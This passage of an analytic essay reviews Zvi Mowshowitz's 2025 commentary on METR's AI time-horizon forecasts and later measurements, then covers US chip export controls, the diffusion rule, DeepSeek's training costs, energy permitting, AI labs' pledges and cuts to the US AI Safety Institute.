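Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to that model's results. The model's time horizon is the *t* at which it succeeds half the time. At that point the log-odds are zero, so *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). The horizon measures how hard a task the AI can manage, not how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes much faster than the human.

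Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would have a one-month horizon in the second half of 2029. A working month is 167 hours, which is 200 times 50 minutes, so reaching it would take about 7.6 doublings, or 53 months. Kwa and colleagues put the date between late 2028 and early 2031. In its summary on LessWrong, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR points out that a tenfold measurement error would shift the date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

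Mowshowitz named *AI #108* after the graph and summed up his reaction as "Yikes." He noted that it covered only coding, and he quoted several doubters. Peter Wildeford observed that AI could do some one-hour programming tasks but not an hour of PowerPoint or therapy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that outside coding, AI couldn't act coherently even for short stretches, such as when editing video or planning a happy hour. Mowshowitz replied that agents were starting to stay coherent outside coding too, though unreliably. He presumed that an AI able to stay coherent through a long coding task could do the same on other tasks with the right setup.

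Agents probably do better at coding because they can run their code to check for mistakes, and developers can train them on millions of problems that a computer grades automatically. Developers can't automatically grade how well an agent plans a happy hour. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both messy and tidy tasks. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own programmers to fix problems in METR's code. A one-hour horizon is therefore closer to an hour of a newcomer's work than to an hour of an experienced employee's.

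Other people thought the line was too flat. Miles Brundage predicted that GPT-5 would be above it if given enough time to think. METR later measured GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 would have given less than an hour and a half.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, called the graph probably the most important single piece of evidence about when AGI would arrive. He expected each doubling to take about 10 percent less time than the one before, and he and Lifland calculated that this would lead to AGI in 2028. If the first doubling takes 7 months and the second takes 6.3, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months, in early 2031. By the end of 2028 it would have doubled nearly ten times, to about five working months. The 2028 date therefore requires either a shorter first doubling or a definition of AGI that a five-month horizon would meet.

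Kokotajlo expected the acceleration because he thought an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would hardly need four more doublings to manage 160-year tasks. A commenter on LessWrong answered that time stops being a good measure of difficulty for tasks that long. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most people who tried for seven years would have failed. Kokotajlo said the discussion had left him less convinced by the argument from definitions. He still found it plausible that going from one hour to ten hours is harder than going from one year to ten years.

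In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so much of the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 was within this easier range. This makes METR's 2025 graph less impressive, but it can't account for the progress since then, nearly all of which was on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

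### The measurements since

By mid-2025 Mowshowitz himself expected AGI somewhat later than he had at the start of the year. METR's measurements then went the other way. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, as METR's David Rein discussed in AXRP's *47* (2026). Seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 would have given about two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for that model and two later ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

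| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The last column shows the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, which matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It rose much less than the 50 percent horizon. The intervals are very wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

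*METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when METR published a new version of the graph with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it wouldn't have reached 40 hours until mid-2028. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of a year and a half. Mowshowitz's guess that agents were one or two iterations from being powerful seems right for coding.

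Patel's and Wildeford's doubts have held up better than their caution about the trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on coding and on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had struggled to use Operator for his expense reports, was not surprised by these results.

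There is some support, however, for Mowshowitz's expectation that the skill would carry over. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, so AI may be years behind in one kind of work while improving just as fast. AI research itself matters most for AGI forecasts, because an AI that could do all of it might speed up everything else. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A separate METR study that month found that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports.

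## Chips, the AI companies and the turn away from safety policy

Mowshowitz expected AI to become dangerous soon, so he wanted the US government to control who could buy the best chips and to keep its ability to test the best models. In January 2025, the British prime minister, the new American president and the biggest maker of AI chips were arguing that holding AI back was the greater danger. He agreed with them about electricity and building permits, but not about safety.

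### The case for speed

Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, began with a prison officer who had a stroke. Doctors used AI to find the blood clot, and the whole procedure took less than three minutes. Starmer expected AI to reduce missed hospital appointments and almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork. He argued that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and others would have to buy them, and that investors and researchers were already choosing where to settle. He concluded that being left behind was the "far bigger risk."

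Starmer accepted all 50 recommendations from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, including faster planning permission for data centers and a twentyfold increase in public computing power. The technology secretary warned in the foreword to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that Britain, the world's third-largest AI market, risked falling behind the United States and China.

The medical part of this case is stronger, because a hospital that adopts such software late may lose patients it could have saved. But imported software would save them just as well, so this is a much better reason for Britain to use AI quickly than to build its own.

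In a statement from Nvidia, vice president Ned Finkle attacked Biden's diffusion rule, a new regulation on how many AI chips each country could buy. He argued that America had gained its lead by competing and by sharing its technology, so that companies and universities around the world built on American systems. He complained that the government had drafted the rule's more than 200 pages in secret, that it would cover hardware found in gaming PCs, and that it would do nothing for US security.

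Nvidia had an obvious interest in the matter. According to Fortune (2025), it earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, and 17 percent of its revenue came from China. But the argument can be right whatever Nvidia's motives are. Countries that can't buy American chips may buy Chinese ones, and their money would help China's chipmakers catch up.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day in office. In its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to identify anything done under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or cancel it. He called Biden's policies barriers to innovation without naming any. The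 United States had kept its lead during the 15 months Biden's order was in force, and Mowshowitz thought the order had no substantial effect on any major American lab.

### The diffusion rule

US export controls limit which countries and companies may buy advanced AI chips. Earlier controls targeted China, but Chinese companies could often get around them through other countries. The diffusion rule, which Biden issued days before leaving office, covered the whole world. According to *AI #99*, close allies could buy almost freely, while most other countries could each buy only about 50,000 chips in total from 2025 to 2027. A third group, which included China, could buy almost none.

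A company from a middle-tier country could buy chips that didn't count toward the country's cap if it became a "validated end user," a buyer the US government trusted. It had to apply in every country where it wanted to build a data center, and show that it met American standards on human rights and on physical, computer and staff security. The rule also restricted the export of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without training it.

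Brazil, India, Israel and Mexico, which had been free to buy chips, were now in the middle tier. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia and Singapore to lose the most, because the final customer for their chips was often ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

The political scientist Henry Farrell described the rule as a bet on five conditions:

1. More computing power keeps producing better AI.
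2. AGI arrives soon.
3. The controls really do keep chips away from China.
4. The US government has the organization to run them.
5. The Trump administration puts the rule into effect.

Mowshowitz thought all five conditions were relevant, but that each was a matter of degree. He didn't think the rule depended on AGI being close, since in almost any future a country with more chips can run more AI and let it reason for longer. He treated the third and fourth conditions as a single question about enforcement, and admitted he didn't know the answer. Miles Brundage kept asking Congress to give far more money to the bureau that enforces export controls.

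Mowshowitz added a drawback to Farrell's list. He thought the good argument against such rules was that they could push countries and companies into working with China, or hurt American allies for no benefit. He also disliked the human rights standards because he thought the rule should be about security alone. He refused to read the draft and relied on Farrell and SemiAnalysis for its contents.

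He had little sympathy for Nvidia. He wrote that each time the government told Nvidia not to sell advanced chips to China, the company worked out exactly what it could still sell without breaking the rules, and the government then tightened them again. He also pointed out that Finkle's statement discussed none of the rule's mechanisms. A week later, Mowshowitz reported that Nvidia had projected no substantive effect on its earnings in its financial statement. That projection is hard to reconcile with Finkle's warning that the rule would damage economic growth worldwide. The most likely explanation is that chips were so scarce that Nvidia could sell elsewhere whatever the rule kept it from selling to India or Brazil. If so, the rule would have started to hurt Nvidia once supply caught up with demand.

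The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected to the rule's burdens on companies and its damage to relations with dozens of countries that Biden had downgraded to the second tier. The second objection is close to the drawback Mowshowitz had added. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that a new rule would replace the old one. Also on May 13, the department warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting others train Chinese models on American chips.

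Farrell's fifth condition had failed. Mowshowitz had agreed with SemiAnalysis that Trump would probably keep the rule, and was wrong. His remark that Trump loves to impose this kind of restriction and then undo it in a deal held up better. In August 2025, as Mowshowitz covered in *AI #129*, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the receipts.

### What DeepSeek really spent

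The $6 million cited for DeepSeek's training covered only the computing for the final run of v3, the model from which DeepSeek made r1. Peter Wildeford compared it to the cost of treating one patient, as opposed to building the hospital. DeepSeek's success had looked like evidence that export controls didn't work, because keeping expensive chips from a Chinese company seemed pointless if it could train a leading model for $6 million.

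The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated DeepSeek's full costs for a year at $500 million or more, and SemiAnalysis estimated what DeepSeek had spent on servers. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator on X, disputed such estimates and thought the company might have spent less than $200 million since it was founded.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 million | Turning v3 into r1 | Epoch AI |
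| $5.5 to $6 million | The final training run of v3 | DeepSeek |
| Under $200 million | Everything DeepSeek ever spent | Teortaxes |
| $500 million to over $1 billion | One year of operations | ChinaTalk |
| About $1.3 billion | Servers alone | SemiAnalysis |

Only the last three conflict, and they differ mainly over how many chips DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, as many as the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. ChinaTalk put the price of an H100, the best-known Hopper chip, at $30,000, so $200 million would buy fewer than 7,000 even if all of it were spent on chips. Mowshowitz sided with SemiAnalysis because it had been reliable before and he couldn't see how its estimate could be so far off. He also couldn't rule out that DeepSeek was lying and had used more chips than it admitted.

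Teortaxes also concluded that if DeepSeek was so efficient that it already had enough chips to reach AGI, export controls had already failed. Mowshowitz thought this highly unlikely. He replied that even if it were true, it would mean that the US had introduced controls "not a moment too soon" and should tighten them as quickly as possible.

There is a sound argument behind this position, though it can look unfalsifiable because it treats high spending by DeepSeek as a sign that it badly needed chips and low spending as a reason the controls were more urgent than ever. Suppose DeepSeek gets as much out of one chip as its rivals get out of five. Keeping 10,000 chips from it then does as much damage as keeping 50,000 from a rival. SemiAnalysis also expected Western labs to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost at once, and when everyone is equally efficient, the side with more chips is ahead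 again.

The argument is weakest in the case Teortaxes described, in which DeepSeek already has enough chips for AGI. Blocking the next shipment wouldn't prevent AGI in that case. Mowshowitz answered that the race would continue, because it would then matter how fast that AGI could build up chip production. This is a reason to keep limiting China's chips even if the limits can't stop China from getting AGI.

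DeepSeek's costs therefore can't show whether the controls are worthwhile, though other evidence could. The case for them would be weaker if Chinese labs kept up with far fewer chips, or if smugglers replaced whatever the US held back. The controls would have backfired if they gave Huawei so many captive customers that China ended up with more computing power than it would have bought from Nvidia.

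In early 2025 Wildeford put DeepSeek six to eight months behind OpenAI and thought it might fall further behind for lack of money and chips. Mowshowitz noted that American labs had access to orders of magnitude more computing power. Yet in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only some months behind the American ones. If the gap stays this small despite the American advantage in computing power, the case for chip controls gets weaker.

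### Power plants and permits

Mowshowitz thought the United States had a serious shortage of electricity. China kept building power plants and America didn't, so if power ever replaced chips as the main limit on AI, America would be in deep trouble. He welcomed Trump's moves to produce more energy and to exempt many projects from NEPA, the law that requires environmental reviews.

Mowshowitz mocked Biden's attempt to solve the same problem. In one of his last orders, Biden called for at least three giant AI data centers on federal land, with permits by the end of 2025, construction from January 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027. He also wanted local communities to approve the projects, electricity to stay cheap for households, and builders to buy American chips where possible. Mowshowitz called this an "everything bagel" and laughed at the deadlines. His serious objection was that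 Biden had told agencies to hurry the permits without removing the legal requirements that made them slow.

That is a good objection, but he dismissed the concern about electricity prices too quickly. People whose bills go up because of a data center can vote and sue, which can delay the next one. Biden's long list would also have required companies using the sites to help the government's testing body evaluate their models for national security and other significant risks, a requirement Mowshowitz might later have been sorry to lose.

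He was less critical of the British plan. He thought having fifty priorities was about as good as having none, but that the help with electricity and the visas for skilled workers might matter. He saw nothing in the plan that made existential risk substantially worse, apart from the missed opportunity to address it.

Mowshowitz did not support every measure against China. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have banned importing AI from China or exporting it there, regardless of how powerful or expensive the AI was. Downloading r1 could plausibly have meant 20 years in prison. Mowshowitz called this absurd. He partly blamed the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a safety bill he considered well crafted, because he thought the veto had left room for much worse laws.

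### What the companies promised

In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump security official, published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* on how Trump could keep America's lead in AI. They warned that China would catch up unless the US tightened its chip controls. They also wanted faster construction of data centers, more AI in government, and federal assessments of the threats AI posed to national security. Mowshowitz agreed with every concrete proposal but was disappointed, because he had hoped Anthropic would avoid this kind of talk about beating China.

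Three weeks later he was much harsher. The researcher Andrew Critch had defended the heads of the leading labs as quite open about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz answered that they had signed a public statement about it and then spent 18 months walking it back. He accused Amodei and Sam Altman of coming close to demanding an all-out, government-funded race.

His own position has some of the same difficulty, because he wanted to keep chips from China, and it is hard to persuade a government to do that without talking about competition with China. His complaint makes most sense as one about emphasis, since a government that hears only about the race with China has little reason to slow down if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

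In early February Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Military AI didn't trouble Mowshowitz much, though he preferred to keep it away from nuclear weapons. He was more concerned that Google had abandoned a pledge, and concluded that nobody should take its future promises of this kind "seriously or literally." In *AI #99* he had used nearly the same words to recommend the labs' forecasts. He trusted the companies to say what they believed about the future of AI, but not to keep inconvenient promises.

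Chris Painter of METR expected AI developers to stop claiming that their models added no risk compared with a world without AI, and to start claiming that they added none compared with other AI. Mowshowitz accepted the second claim as a defense only if the other model was clearly more dangerous. Otherwise each company could point to its rival, and all of them could keep releasing riskier models.

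### Testing and reporting

Mowshowitz was infuriated when British prime minister Keir Starmer said that "fears of a small risk" too often make people miss a massive opportunity. He took the remark as Starmer's entire reason for ignoring existential risk.

The full speech doesn't support such a harsh reading. Starmer made the remark while talking about excessive caution in public services. Earlier he had praised the previous government for founding the AI Safety Institute, promised to build on it, and announced that Britain would lead an international safety test that month. But he never mentioned that AI might escape human control, and he planned to test AI before regulating it, which works only if the tests reveal the danger while there is still time to act.

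Mowshowitz cared most about the part of Biden's order that set a reporting requirement for companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Revoking the order didn't automatically cancel rules that agencies had already put in place, but he had seen several claims that this requirement was the one part agencies had never finished implementing. If so, he wrote, the idea of leaving AI safety to the federal government had been tested and had failed, and the states would have to act.

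A bigger threat came in February, when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary employees at NIST, meaning those recently hired or promoted, expected to lose their jobs imminently. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that they included virtually the whole staff of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), NIST's testing body for advanced models. According to Fortune (2025), neither NIST nor AISI had a permanent head at the time.

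Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) linked the plan to Vice President Vance's remark at the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. AISI's staff had not been invited to the summit. Mowshowitz suspected that the administration was simply looking for people it could fire, and that new employees were the easiest. He warned that the government would lose its only way to test models for dangers involving classified information, and that the cuts would also hurt American chip manufacturing. He asked readers to do whatever they could, and thought it would help most if people who weren't typical safety advocates spoke up on X.

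Some readers worried that this would backfire. One had called members of Congress but feared that a public campaign would also rouse people who wanted the staff gone. The same reader passed on a warning that too much attention from people concerned with existential risk would make AISI look like a safety project and therefore make it a target. Others were reportedly working on the problem quietly, but the reader didn't entirely trust them to handle it.

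Mowshowitz's point about chip manufacturing was better suited to this administration, and other critics made it too. In *Cuts will harm US ability to lead in AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected AISI and the federal chip program to lose more than half their staff. Its president called the savings "a gift to China." A writer for Lawfare argued that the cuts would make Trump's own AI goals harder to reach and could encourage states to regulate more.

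The cuts were much smaller than people had feared. Commerce had threatened to fire up to 500 people at NIST, according to Broadband Breakfast. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that Commerce dismissed 73 in early March, 42 of them hired under the law that funds American chipmaking. Ball wrote that the administration had amended its memo on probationary staff to say that it wasn't ordering agencies to fire them, and that the threat to AISI had not been carried out. It is impossible to tell whether the public campaign helped, but it doesn't seem to have done the harm that readers feared.

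In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. During the government shutdown that autumn, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported new firings that threatened AI work at NIST and at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls. These firings put Farrell's fourth condition in doubt even for the controls that Trump had kept.

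The administration eventually returned to testing. In 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that it was accepting, "kicking and screaming," that catastrophic risks were real and that it needed a role in supervising the release of the most advanced models. By then the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Anthropic's Mythos and fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.
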